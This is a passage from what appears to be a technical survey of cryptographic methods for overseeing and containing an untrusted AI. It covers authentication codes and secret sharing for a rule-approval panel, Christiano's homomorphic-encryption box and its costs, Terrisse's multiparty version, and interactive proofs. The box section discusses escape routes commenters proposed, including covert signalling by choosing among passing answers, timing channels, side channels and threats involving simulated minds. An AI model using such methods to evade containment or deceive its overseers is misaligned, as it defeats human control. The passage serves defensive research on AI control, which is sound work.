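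Perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message. *Perfect Secrecy and Statistical Authentication* (Wichs and Dippel, 2017) proves this with a brute-force attack. The adversary decrypts the ciphertext with every possible key and lists the results. If there are fewer keys than messages, at least one message is missing from the list, so the adversary learns that the panel didn't send it. There are 2^t messages of t bits, so perfect secrecy requires at least 2^t keys, and singling out one of those keys takes t bits. Compressing the message first allows a shorter key, because the key only has to match the information in the message.

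With a short key, uncertainty about the message soon disappears as the ciphertext gets longer. The three intercepted letters in Section 1 could stand for many words, but Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of English under the same kind of cipher leave only one plausible solution. Using a pad twice is also dangerous, because adding the two ciphertexts bit by bit cancels the key and leaves the sum of the two messages, which often reveals both.

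### A one-time authentication code

Perfect secrecy does not prevent tampering. If the AI changes an intercepted 1 to a 0, it reverses the panel's vote without knowing what the vote was. The controller also needs a way to tell that a message came from the panel and was not altered.

A one-time authentication code uses a secret key of two random numbers, a and b, which the panel and the controller share. The panel numbers its proposed rule sets from 0 to 100. To approve rule set m, it sends m with the tag

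tag = a·m + b (mod 101)

With a = 42 and b = 10, the tag for rule set 3 is the remainder when 136 is divided by 101, which is 35. The controller does the same calculation and accepts only if the tags match.

The AI sees the message 3 and the tag 35, and wants the controller to load rule set 4 instead. For each of the 101 possible values of a, exactly one value of b gives the tag 35, so 101 equally likely keys remain. The tag for rule set 4 is 35 + a, which is different for each key. Whatever the AI does, its forgery succeeds with probability 1/101. Replacing 101 with a 128-bit prime lowers the chance to about 2^-128.

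A second tag under the same key would let the AI recover the key. If the panel also sent 77 as the tag for rule set 4, the AI could subtract one tag from the other to get a = 42 and then solve for b.

Real rule files are much longer than one number. Gilbert, MacWilliams and Sloane designed the first practical code of this kind, but it needed a long secret for a long message. Wegman and Carter, in *New hash functions and their use in authentication and set equality* (1981), showed how to use a short one. *Protecting Communications Against Forgery* (Bernstein, 2003) gives a simple version, which splits the file into up to a million 128-bit blocks and treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial. The tag is the polynomial's value at a secret point, plus a secret number that masks it. For any two different files, at most a million of the 2^128 possible points give any particular difference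 between their tags, so a forgery succeeds with probability below 2^-108. The secret point can be reused, but each new file needs a new mask.

An AI can keep trying to forge messages. Bernstein considers a forger that sends a billion messages a second for a million years, and puts its total chance of success below 2^-33, about one in nine billion. More computing power doesn't improve these odds, because only the controller can test a guess, and the forger must send a message for each test.

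### Why public-key signatures cannot do this

Anyone can verify a public-key signature, so a forger can skip Section 1's search for the secret key and search for a signature directly. If valid signatures are at most L bits long, an adversary with unlimited computation can forge one on any message it chooses by running the public verification procedure on every string of up to L bits until one passes. The search must succeed because the real signer can sign that message, so a valid signature exists. If verification is randomized, the adversary computes each string's probability of passing and sends the string with the highest probability.

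The argument covers every public-key signature scheme, including those meant to resist quantum computers. Even against an adversary with unlimited computation, a verifier can use public checking to establish whether a claim is true, as in the interactive proofs of Section 5, but not who sent a message.

The argument doesn't apply to the authentication code, because the check is secret. But the controller knows a and b, so it could have made any tag itself. As Bernstein notes, a receiver can't use such a tag to convince a third party that the sender approved the message. If an auditor later asks whether the panel approved rule set 3, the controller's copy of the tag won't prove that it did.

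Chaum and Roijakkers devised the first signatures that several people can check without relying on computational limits for security. *Multiparty Quantum Signature Schemes* (Arrazola, Wallden and Andersson, 2015) proved that such schemes are secure only if any two recipients are unlikely to share a verification rule. Otherwise, a dishonest recipient could search for a string that passed its own check and know that it would pass the other's too. Because the rules differ, honest recipients may disagree about whether a signature is valid, so the scheme also needs a way to settle disputes, such as a majority vote.

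*Unconditionally secure digital signatures implemented in an 8-user quantum network* (2022) tested such a scheme. The signer gave each of the seven recipients its own set of secret hash functions, and the recipients then secretly swapped some of them. This kept a dishonest signer from knowing who would check with which function, and so from making one recipient accept a signature that another would reject. The method fails if more than half of the participants are dishonest. *Must the Communication Graph of MPC Protocols be an Expander?* (2023) explains that the signer also has to know all the verifiers in advance and that the keys have to grow with the number of signatures.

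The limit applies even to quantum public keys. *Quantum Digital Signatures* (Gottesman and Chuang, 2001) describes a scheme in which the public key is a quantum state that reveals only part of the private key. But anyone who collects enough copies can measure them and determine the state completely, so the signer may hand out only a limited number.

The panel can tolerate the loss of public verification because it has only one controller to convince and can arrange separate keys with an auditor.

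### Splitting the approval key

If every member of the panel holds a and b, the AI needs to deceive or bribe only one of them. Secret sharing removes this weakness. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's method instead gives each scientist one number.

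To share a = 42 so that any two members can recover it, a trusted dealer picks a random slope, say 17, and draws the line 42 + 17x, again modulo 101. The three members receive the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 59, 76 and 93. Any two of them can find the line from their values. For example, the first two subtract 59 from 76 to get the slope, 17, and subtract 17 from 59 to get 42.

One share reveals nothing about the secret. A member who holds 59 knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 59. The slope would be 59 if the secret were 0, or 9 if the secret were 50. Each of the 101 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all slopes were equally likely, so no amount of computation can narrow the choice. To require k members instead of two, the dealer replaces the line with a random polynomial of degree k − 1.

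The panel never has to reconstruct the key. Suppose the dealer also shares b = 10 with a slope of 5, so the members' shares of b are 15, 20 and 25. To approve rule set 3, each member multiplies their share of a by 3 and adds their share of b. The first member gets 3 × 59 + 15 = 192, or 91 modulo 101, and the second gets 3 × 76 + 20 = 248, or 46. These are two points on a new line with slope 46 − 91 = −45, so its value at zero is 91 + 45 = 136, or 35, which is the correct tag. Neither member has learned a or b, and the AI needs two accomplices to approve anything.

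Shamir also describes how to renew the shares. The dealer draws a new line through the same secret, and everyone destroys their old share. The AI then can't combine a share it stole last year with one it steals this year.

Secret sharing protects a secret only from adversaries that have no other way to learn it. The internet's domain name system has a master key that any five of seven key-holders can recover, according to the textbook chapter *Secret Sharing*. But anyone can look up the matching public key, so an adversary with unlimited computation could derive the master key from it without the key-holders.

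### Joint computation and the number of honest members

Members can also report wrong shares. If the second member reports 47 instead of 46, the tag comes out as 34 and the controller rejects it. A lying member can therefore block an approval, but not forge one. The third member's share would reveal that someone lied, because the three points wouldn't fall on one line, but it wouldn't show who. A fourth member's share would identify the liar, because the three honest points would fall on one line and the false point wouldn't.

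*Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, 1988) and *Multiparty Unconditionally Secure Protocols* (Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård, 1988) extended this idea from sharing secrets to computing with them. Both papers proved that a group can compute any function of its members' secret inputs while revealing only the result. The panel could use this to find out whether a proposal has a majority without anyone learning how the others voted. It could also compute Bernstein's tags for long files, which requires multiplying shared secrets.

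Each member first splits their input into shares and gives one to every member. Adding the shares of two secrets gives shares of the sum, but multiplication takes more steps. If polynomials of degree t hide two secrets, multiplying the shares gives points on a polynomial of degree 2t that hides the product. Determining that polynomial takes 2t + 1 points, so there must be at least 2t + 1 members. The members add random polynomials whose value at zero is 0, so that the result leaks nothing about the inputs, and then use a fixed formula to reduce the degree to t. They repeat these steps until they have computed the whole function, and then reveal their shares of the answer.

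The number of dishonest members the group can tolerate depends on what they do. If they follow the protocol but pool what they see, they must be fewer than half of the group. If they may also lie or sabotage the computation, they must be fewer than a third, because otherwise the honest members can't even be sure of agreeing on a single message. Beaver's *Secure Multiparty Protocols and Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems Tolerating a Faulty Minority* raised that limit to just under half for groups with a broadcast channel, which forces every sender to tell everyone the same thing.

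| Behavior of the dishonest members | Limit among n members | Panel of 3 | Panel of 4 | Panel of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They follow the protocol but share what they learn | fewer than n/2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| They may do anything | fewer than n/3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| They may do anything, but there is a broadcast channel | fewer than n/2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

So the panel of three should either recruit a fourth member or find a reliable way to broadcast. The protocol by Ben-Or and colleagues never gives a wrong result within these limits, while the one by Chaum and colleagues has a tiny chance of error. Both need a private channel between each pair of members, on which nobody else can read or alter messages.

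A two-person example shows why the limit of one half is a real barrier. Each person holds a secret bit, and they want to learn whether at least one of the bits is 1. Someone who holds a 1 already knows the answer, so that person must not learn anything about the other bit from the conversation. Each possible conversation must therefore have the same probability for the inputs (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). That probability is a product α × β, where α depends only on the first person's bit and β only on the second's. If the product is the same for those three inputs, then neither α nor β changes with the bits, so each conversation has the same probability for (0, 0) as well. But the answer for (0, 0) is different, so a person holding a 0 cannot learn the answer from the conversation. With a hardness assumption, two people can do this computation safely, because the conversation may contain information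 that neither has the computing power to extract.

In these theorems, a panel member counts as dishonest whatever the reason, including when the AI has bribed, threatened or persuaded them, or controls their computer. No calculation can show that fewer than a third of a real panel will ever be dishonest in this sense.

### Limited storage and quantum keys

All of these methods consume shared keys, and there are two ways to produce more of them without assuming that a problem is hard.

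In 1992 Ueli Maurer proposed a model that limits the adversary's storage instead of its computation. A public source broadcasts more random bits than anyone can store. The panel and the controller share a short key, which picks out, say, 40 positions in the stream for each new bit of pad. Both sides add up the bits at those positions, and the pad bit is 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. If the AI has recorded half of the stream, it has all 40 bits with a probability of about 2^-40, and if it lacks even one, the pad bit is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Later proofs also cover an adversary that stores any summary of the stream it chooses.

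The storage limit has to hold only during the broadcast. An AI that later acquires more memory, or even learns the short key, cannot recover the parts of the broadcast it did not store. But someone has to estimate how much an AI can store across every machine it can reach, and then build a source that broadcasts more than that.

Quantum key distribution relies on physics for its secrecy. One side sends single photons, each in a randomly chosen state, and the other side measures them. An eavesdropper can't measure the photons without disturbing some of them, so the two sides compare a sample of their results, estimate how much information has leaked, and distill a shorter key that the eavesdropper knows almost nothing about. Unlimited computation doesn't help the eavesdropper, provided that quantum mechanics is correct and the equipment meets the assumptions of the security proof.

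An AI in the middle could still run the protocol separately with each side, pretending to be the other. To prevent this, the two sides have to authenticate their discussion with a one-time code, so they need a shared secret before they start. Cederlöf, in the thesis *Authentication in quantum key growing*, prefers the term "key growing" for this reason. The thesis also identifies a flaw in how such systems handled authentication, which made undetected eavesdropping almost certain over a long period of use, and proposes a fix. Many systems produce too little quantum key for one-time pads, so they have fed it into an ordinary cipher such as AES, which an adversary with unlimited computation could break.

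### The price in keys and trust

A small panel could manage the amount of key required. If it approves ten rule files a day for ten years, Bernstein's code uses about 4.7 million secret bits, less than a megabyte. Encrypting the files with one-time pads as well, at 16 megabytes each, would take about 584 gigabytes of key, which fits on one disk. Under any scheme, holding the chance of forgery to 2^-n over ℓ messages takes at least (ℓ + 1) × n bits of key.

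Key distribution rules these methods out for the internet, because each pair of users needs its own secret. Four members and a controller form 10 pairs, but a million users would form about 500 billion. *Advances in Quantum Cryptography* (2019) says the need for pairwise secrets is probably why few researchers followed up on the signatures of Chaum and Roijakkers.

The keys have to come from a physical source of randomness, because an AI with unlimited computation could break a scheme that generates them all from one short secret. Bernstein describes a protocol of this kind, which stretches 128 random bits into as many masks as the users want, and Brassard (1983) took a similar approach in *On Computationally Secure Authentication Tags Requiring Short Secret Shared Keys*. After a few messages, probably only one short secret fits all the tags, and the AI would find it by trying all 2^128.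 The proofs also assume that the physical source has no bias, and an AI with complete knowledge would know of any bias it had.

The panel's design also makes the controller a target, because the controller stores a and b, and an AI that read them could approve any rules it liked. In the Governable AI design, the controller stores only public keys, so reading its memory would not help an AI forge a signature. Giving up the hardness assumption protects the panel from an AI with unlimited computation, but it makes a leak more damaging. Public-key signatures might well be safer against an AI with complete knowledge and ordinary hardware.

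## Running an AI inside homomorphic encryption

The panel in Section 3 encrypted its own messages and left the AI free to attack everything else. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), Christiano proposed encrypting the AI instead. The operators encrypt an untrusted AI's code, run it without decrypting it, and check its answer while the answer is still encrypted. They decrypt the answer only if it passes the check.

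Christiano doubted that an AI could be contained just by denying it a screen or a network connection. A running computer gives off heat and radio waves, and it is hard to predict what a superintelligent program could do with them. Under homomorphic encryption, everything the AI computes exists only as ciphertexts, which look like random numbers to anyone without the key.

### Computing with encrypted bits

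A computer normally has to decrypt data before working on it. Homomorphic encryption lets it compute directly on the ciphertexts and produce an encrypted result, without the key. For decades, the known schemes allowed only certain operations. *Limitations on information theoretically secure quantum homomorphic encryption* (Yu, Pérez-Delgado and Fitzsimons, 2014) credits Craig Gentry with creating the first fully homomorphic scheme, which allows any computation, in 2009.

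A scheme that Gentry and three colleagues published in 2010 uses only whole numbers, and a toy version fits on a page. The secret key is an odd number p, here 101. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, the sender picks a small random number r and a larger random number q and computes

c = m + 2r + pq

To decrypt c, the key holder divides by p and looks at the remainder, which is m + 2r. If it is odd, the bit was 1, and if it is even, the bit was 0. Here are two encryptions of 1:

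1 + 2 × 2 + 101 × 7 = 712

1 + 2 × 1 + 101 × 5 = 508

Someone who doesn't know p can still add and multiply these ciphertexts. Their sum is 1,220, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 101 and so decrypts to 0. This is correct because 1 + 1 = 0 in single-bit arithmetic. Their product is 361,696, which leaves a remainder of 15 and so decrypts to 1, the correct value of 1 × 1.

Addition and multiplication of bits are enough to build any logic circuit, and therefore to run any program for a fixed number of steps. The program can itself be encrypted. Several commenters on the proposal thought that homomorphic encryption hides only data, but Christiano pointed out that a program is data for an interpreter. The operators' computer runs a public interpreter, which takes the AI's encrypted code as input.

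### Noise and bootstrapping

The term 2r, called noise, protects the key p. Without it, encryptions of 0 would be exact multiples of p, such as 707 and 505, and Euclid's algorithm would quickly find their greatest common divisor, 101, which is the key. Adding noise makes the ciphertexts only close to multiples of p. Anyone can still find a key as small as 101 by trial and error, but researchers know no feasible way to find one when the numbers are long enough.

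Noise also limits how much the computer can calculate. The two ciphertexts above have remainders of 5 and 3, and their product has a remainder of 15. Multiplying that product by 712 raises the remainder to 75, which still decrypts correctly. Multiplying by 712 again would raise it to 375, but a remainder can't exceed 100, so it wraps around to 72. Because 72 is even, the result decrypts to 0 instead of 1, the product of four ones. A larger key allows more multiplications, but still only a limited number.

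Gentry's solution was bootstrapping. The key holder encrypts the secret key and gives the result to the computer. When a ciphertext becomes too noisy, the computer runs the decryption procedure on it inside the encryption, using the encrypted key. Decryption removes the old noise, and because it takes place inside the encryption, its output is a new ciphertext for the same bit. The procedure adds some noise, but the amount doesn't depend on how noisy the old ciphertext was. If the new noise is low enough to allow at least one more multiplication, the computer can keep computing indefinitely.

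Bootstrapping usually requires the extra assumption that an encryption of the secret key under its own public key doesn't help an attacker. The operators can avoid this assumption by using a chain of keys, each encrypted under the next, but then they have to fix the length of the computation in advance. Christiano's AI runs for a fixed time anyway, so a box could use such a chain if the operators can store all the keys.

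### Learning with errors

Most modern schemes rely on a problem called learning with errors. The secret is a list of numbers, and an attacker sees many equations involving them, each slightly wrong.

Suppose the secret is the pair (3, 7) and all arithmetic is modulo 101. To encrypt the bit 1, the sender picks a random pair, say (10, 20), and computes 3 × 10 + 7 × 20 = 170, which is 69 modulo 101. The sender then adds the bit and an even amount of noise, say 4, and publishes 10, 20 and 74. The key holder subtracts 69 from 74 to get 5, which is odd, so the bit was 1. Without noise, anyone who knew the encrypted bits could solve two such equations for the secret numbers. The noise adds errors that grow as the attacker combines equations, and with hundreds of unknowns they soon become too large for this method to work.

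A cipher needs a problem whose typical cases are hard (Section 1). Oded Regev proved in 2005 that an efficient method for typical cases of learning with errors would give an efficient quantum algorithm for the hardest cases of certain lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and one of these problems is to estimate the shortest distance between two points. This is better evidence than most ciphers have, but nobody has proved that the lattice problems are hard. Practical schemes tend to use a variant called ring learning with errors, which gives the equations extra structure. The structure makes ciphertexts smaller, but an attacker might exploit it. In 2026 an AI model found a new attack on a signature scheme based on another lattice problem (Section 8).

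### From the encrypted AI to a decrypted answer

Suppose the operators want the prime factors of a large number. They generate the keys on an isolated machine and encrypt the AI's code, the number and any background data. A second computer, which never receives the secret key, runs the AI for a fixed number of steps and keeps an encrypted output of fixed length. The operators then delete the rest of the AI's encrypted state.

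The second computer next runs a checking program on the output, still inside the encryption. The program tests whether the factors are prime, are in increasing order, and multiply to the right number. The result is one encrypted bit, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The computer can multiply every bit of the answer by this result, which turns a failed answer into a string of zeros before anyone decrypts it.

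In Christiano's more ambitious original example, the operators would ask the AI, called Hal, to design a second AI that is provably friendly to humans. If the design passed the check, they would run the new AI inside the encryption as well and decrypt only its output.

### Why a leak would break the encryption

If the encryption is secure, no feasible observer can tell noticeably better than chance whether the second computer is running Hal or a harmless program of the same length. This holds even if the observer sees everything about that computer, including its memory, power use and radio emissions. Otherwise, an adversary could use the observer to win the encryption game from Section 1. The adversary would submit Hal's code and the harmless program as its two messages, run the ciphertext it gets back, and guess according to the observer's report. Running Hal therefore has no detectable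 effect that running the harmless program would not have.

The argument treats Hal, the computer, and the observer together as a single adversarial algorithm. Hal adds only the steps that the operators' computer performs. Suppose the encrypted run and the observer's analysis take 2^90 steps in total, or about 39 years on the Section 1 machine, which performs 10^18 steps a second. If every attack with a noticeable chance of success takes at least 2^128 steps, the observer learns nothing useful, even if Hal is the most intelligent program that could run in that time. The argument assumes a limit on Hal's computation but not on its intelligence. It also assumes that the physical processes around the computer, such as radio waves, don't amount to an infeasibly large computation.

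The hardness assumption must also be true. If a fast algorithm for learning with errors exists, the guarantee fails, and an outsider with unlimited insight could recover Hal's code from the ciphertexts and run it. An outsider with unlimited computation could do the same by trying every possible secret key. Hal itself would still be confined unless something outside the encryption decrypted the ciphertexts.

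Commenters suggested several ways Hal could escape. One was to use the public key to search for messages whose ciphertexts would mean something to people outside. But Hal can't predict the ciphertexts, because the encryption uses random numbers that Hal doesn't know. Another was to pause and resume in a pattern like Morse code. But the second computer can't read the encrypted data, so the data can't affect when that computer pauses. It has to compute both branches of every "if" and follow a schedule fixed in advance.

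One commenter pointed to Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that let one program read another's secrets. These would not matter on the second computer, because the security proof already covers an observer who sees everything there. A software bug there could corrupt Hal's answer but couldn't decrypt it, because that computer doesn't have the secret key. The machine that generates the keys and decrypts the output needs protection. A flaw like the one in Debian's key generator would defeat the encryption, and Christiano acknowledged that this machine could leak the secret key through radiation.

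### Checks and the answers that pass them

An answer that passes the check still reaches people. If only one answer would pass, Hal can only give it or withhold it. If 1,024 answers would pass, Hal can send a 10-bit message by choosing among them. A commenter suggested asking for a textbook on how to build a friendly AI. Christiano thought this channel would be far too powerful, even if several groups of researchers rewrote the book in turn before anyone used it.

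Hal can also influence people without sending anything. One commenter expected a hostile AI to create humanlike minds inside the box and threaten to harm them. The operators could predict this from the kind of program they had encrypted, so the threat might work without being sent. The proof limits the physical effects of the computation, but not what people do because of their beliefs about it.

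The check needs a formal definition of an acceptable answer, which is easy to write for factoring but very hard for friendliness. One critic thought it very unlikely that humans would learn to verify a friendly AI built by a hostile superintelligence before they could build one themselves. A defender of the scheme replied that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so humans would need only a precise statement of friendliness, and the AI could supply the proof. But the defender admitted that writing the statement might be as hard as the original problem. Section 6 covers formal definitions of safety.

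Christiano called the friendliness test the scheme's weak point and suggested starting with simpler checks. For example, Hal might have to find a short program that predicts some physical data, and the operators would learn only whether Hal had succeeded. The checking program receives a string of fixed length and can be small enough to verify formally. Another commenter proposed running several different checkers. If two checkers each had a 50% chance of an exploitable flaw, the chance that both would fail would be only 25%. This assumes that their flaws are independent, which a third participant saw no way to establish.

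### The key holder

Whoever holds the secret key can ignore the check and decrypt whatever the AI wrote. A commenter worried that someone would do this out of curiosity after a failed run. In response, Christiano proposed destroying the secret key and keeping a restricted one that decrypts only approved outputs.

Ordinary homomorphic encryption has no such key. One way to create it would be to hide the full key inside a program that anyone can run but nobody can take apart. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can protect every program this way, at least under the strongest definition of hiding. Cryptographers have since developed candidates for a weaker form, called indistinguishability obfuscation. Christiano later wrote that this weaker form would suit the box better than homomorphic encryption but would be even slower.

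Today's systems tend to divide the key among several people instead. *Does FHE deserve this much attention?* reports that many blockchain systems that compute on encrypted data rely on committees to manage keys and decrypt results. A committee could control a box in the same way, using the secret sharing described in Section 3. *FHE Can't Save Us* (2024) recommends this because a single key holder would decide whether and when to release a superintelligent system, and giving one person that much power might be as dangerous as the AI. But if enough committee members agree to break the rules, they can still decrypt anything.

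### The cost of encrypted computation

In 2010 Christiano estimated that, with special hardware, an ordinary program might run "only a couple billion times slower" inside the encryption. He thought researchers might eventually reduce the slowdown to a factor of about 100.

Researchers can now run small language models on encrypted prompts. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. One Nvidia H100, a data-center chip, took 366 seconds to process an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, which are words or parts of words. An earlier method took 1,652 seconds on the same chip. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for the same model and prompt length on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight. These times don't include writing a reply.

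The chip would need roughly 10 milliseconds to do this without encryption, since it can read the model's 16 gigabytes of weights from memory in about 5. Encryption therefore makes the task around 10,000 times slower on one chip. Much of the slowdown comes from operations that maintain the encryption. You et al. measured 18.8 milliseconds for one such operation, bootstrapping, on an H100, which is longer than the unencrypted model would need for the whole prompt.

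A box for an untrusted AI would need more computation and storage than these systems, because they are designed to protect the user's prompt from the company that runs the model. In the design by Fan et al., the server holds the weights unencrypted and multiplies them by encrypted data, which takes less computation than multiplying two ciphertexts. Christiano's box has to encrypt the weights too. At the settings You et al. use to test bootstrapping, a full-size ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers in about 23 megabytes, or about 700 bytes per number. Storing 8 billion weights this way would take more than 5 terabytes, although some of them might fit in smaller ciphertexts.

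*FHE Can't Save Us* puts the slowdown at between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times and calls it prohibitive, especially if developers also have to encrypt training. At 10,000 times, a three-month training run would take 2,500 years on the same hardware. The post's general formula is too pessimistic because it doubles the computation with each additional sequential step. With bootstrapping, computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of operations, which is why a model with 32 layers can run at all. The economic argument doesn't depend on the formula. Even a tenfold slowdown would multiply a developer's computing bill by ten, and a competitor that didn't use a box would avoid the expense.

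Christiano came to a similar view. In a comment on *AI Safety Bounty for Practical Homomorphic Encryption*, he wrote that even a tenfold overhead would probably be too much and that cheaper protection against leaks made more sense. He also expected widely deployed AI systems to cause trouble well before an AI used in such a limited way could be transformative. He still thinks the cryptography in his proposal is sound but no longer endorses the idea.

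*Meeting in the Middle* (Magri, Marsh and Gebheim, 2026) reports that companies that want to protect data during computation mostly use trusted hardware. This is much faster than homomorphic encryption, but users have to trust the manufacturer, and attackers have extracted secrets from such chips through side channels, such as variations in timing or power use.

### Terrisse's box with perfect secrecy

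Christiano's box would be stronger if it didn't need a hardness assumption. But proving that a homomorphic scheme is secure against every feasible attack would prove that P differs from NP, and Christiano called such a proof "wildly out of reach". Terrisse (2023), in *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, hoped to avoid the assumption with a scheme that, like the one-time pad, has perfect secrecy. Terrisse planned to use a homomorphic scheme by Min Liang that runs only on quantum computers and slows programs by at most a factor of three.

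About four months later, Terrisse's *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy* reported a flaw in Liang's scheme. The controlled NOT, a quantum operation, flips a target bit if a control bit is 1. In Liang's scheme, the ciphertext changed exactly when the underlying data changed, so an observer who applied the operation and saw no change knew that the control bit was 0. Terrisse wrote to Liang about the flaw but received no reply. A partial repair had one person update the keys while another updated the ciphertext, but it worked only for a limited set of operations, which are not enough to run every program.

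Yu and colleagues proved a theorem in 2014 that rules out an efficient scheme of this kind. The reason is easiest to see without quantum mechanics. Under perfect secrecy, a given ciphertext could be an encryption of any input x, each under a different key. If the computer applies a function f to the ciphertext, the result must decrypt to f(x) under the key for x, for every x at once. The encrypted result therefore contains the complete table of values of f. For a function that takes n bits and returns one, that table has 2^n entries, so a 100-bit input would require an encrypted result of about 10^30 bits.

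Yu and colleagues proved that quantum computers can't avoid this exponential growth if the scheme has to handle every function without error. *Limitations on Transversal Computation through Quantum Homomorphic Encryption* (2017) extends the result to schemes that leak a little information. An efficient homomorphic scheme that runs on a single computer therefore has to assume that the adversary's computing power is limited.

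In July 2026 Terrisse switched to running the AI on several computers. *A solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* uses the method of Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård from Section 3. Three computers each receive one share of the AI's code, run the program jointly and return shares of the result. Someone who observes only one of the computers learns nothing about the AI, even with unlimited computation.

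Terrisse demonstrated the method on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules and can in principle run any program. The protected version took about three times as long as the ordinary one. The test kept all three sets of shares on one machine, so it did not include the time messages take to travel between computers. Terrisse recommends placing the computers at least a kilometer apart, because signals from one might otherwise reach another. At that distance, each round of messages takes at least 3.3 microseconds, and a program with a billion successive rounds would spend almost an hour waiting.

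The proof also assumes that the three computers follow the protocol and keep their shares apart. Anyone who copies the shares from two of the computers can reconstruct the AI's code without breaking any encryption.

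## Interactive proofs and debate with an unlimited prover

The box in Section 4 releases an answer only after a program has checked it. Checking is easy for factoring, but much harder for a claim that the first player can force a win in a long board game, because the winning strategy may be far too large to write down. Interactive proofs make such claims checkable by having the checker question the AI, choosing its questions at random so that the AI can't prepare for them.

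Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computation tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. The verifier runs in polynomial time and can toss coins. The proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and sound, meaning that the verifier almost never accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. Soundness requires no hardness assumption. The prover may know the verifier's program and every theorem in mathematics, but it does not know the coin tosses that the verifier keeps secret or hasn't made yet.

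### Questions the prover cannot predict

Suppose the verifier is color-blind and holds two balls, and the prover claims that one is red and the other green. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. If the colors differ, the prover can always tell. If the balls are identical, the prover sees the same thing either way and is right only half the time. A prover making a false claim therefore has about a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly in all 20 of 20 rounds, however much computing power it has.

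This test fails if the prover learns the result of the coin toss before answering. But Goldwasser and Michael Sipser later proved that any claim with an interactive proof also has one in which the verifier reveals each toss immediately, as long as the prover can't foresee the next toss.

### The sum-check protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the sum-check protocol around 1990. It lets a verifier check the sum of a polynomial's values over all inputs of zeros and ones, without adding them up. Take the polynomial

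g(x, y) = 2x + xy + 3y (mod 101)

Its values at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 0, 3, 2 and 6, so the sum is 11. The protocol runs as follows:

1. The prover claims that the sum is 11. It leaves x as a variable X, adds g(X, 0) = 2X to g(X, 1) = 3X + 3, and sends the result, 5X + 3.
2. The verifier checks that this line's values at 0 and 1, which are 3 and 8, add up to 11. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10. The line's value there is 53, so the prover must now show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 53.
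3. The prover sends g(10, Y) = 13Y + 20. The verifier checks that 20 + 33 = 53 and picks another random number, say 7. This line's value at 7 is 111, which is 10 modulo 101.
4. The verifier computes g(10, 7) itself, gets 10 as well, and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 12. It can't send 5X + 3, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, so it has to send a different line, such as 6X + 3, whose values there are 3 and 9. Two different lines modulo 101 agree at one point at most, and these two agree only at X = 0. If the verifier picks 0, the false claim goes undetected, because the prover can answer honestly from then on. If the verifier picks 10, the prover has to defend another false total, 63 instead of 53, and gets one more chance in the next round. Each of the two rounds gives the prover at most a 1/101 chance, so cheating succeeds with probability at most 2/101. An unlimited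 prover can do no better, because it must send each line before the verifier picks the number.

The savings grow with the number of variables. A polynomial in 100 variables has 2^100 values to add up, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds and evaluates the polynomial once. If each variable appears only to the first power and the arithmetic uses a 128-bit prime, a cheating prover succeeds with probability below 2^-121. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) formalizes the protocol in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

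Sum-check also leaves the prover little room for hidden messages. In Section 4, an AI could communicate by choosing among several acceptable answers. In each round of sum-check, only one line is likely to pass the later checks, so the prover can do little except send that line or fail.

### IP = PSPACE

Many problems can be rewritten as sums. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. This turns a logical formula into a polynomial that equals 1 for each combination of true and false inputs that satisfies the formula and 0 for every other combination, so summing over all combinations counts the solutions. A prover can therefore use sum-check to show that a formula has no solutions, although nobody knows how to write a short conventional proof for every such formula.

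Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and perfect play in games with a limited number of turns. Every problem with an interactive proof also lies in PSPACE, so the class of such problems, IP, equals PSPACE. *State of the Art Report* (2023) dates this result, Shamir's theorem, to 1992.

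The theorem means that an AI with unlimited computation could convince a laptop that the first player wins a certain game when that is true, but could convince it of the opposite only by extraordinary luck. This limits which claims even an unlimited adversary can get the verifier to accept, but not what else the AI does.

### Proofs and arguments

Many practical systems offer a weaker guarantee, called an argument, which is sound only against provers that run in polynomial time. In exchange, an argument can be very short and work without back-and-forth between prover and verifier. The best known are succinct arguments, or SNARKs, which blockchains use to check long computations. Many SNARKs are also zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing except that the claim is true.

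Hash functions often provide the savings. In a design that goes back to Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali, the prover writes a long proof, hashes it down to a short fingerprint and sends only the fingerprint. The verifier asks for the proof's contents at a few random positions and checks that they match the fingerprint. A prover that can find collisions could wait to learn the positions and then reveal whatever contents would pass.

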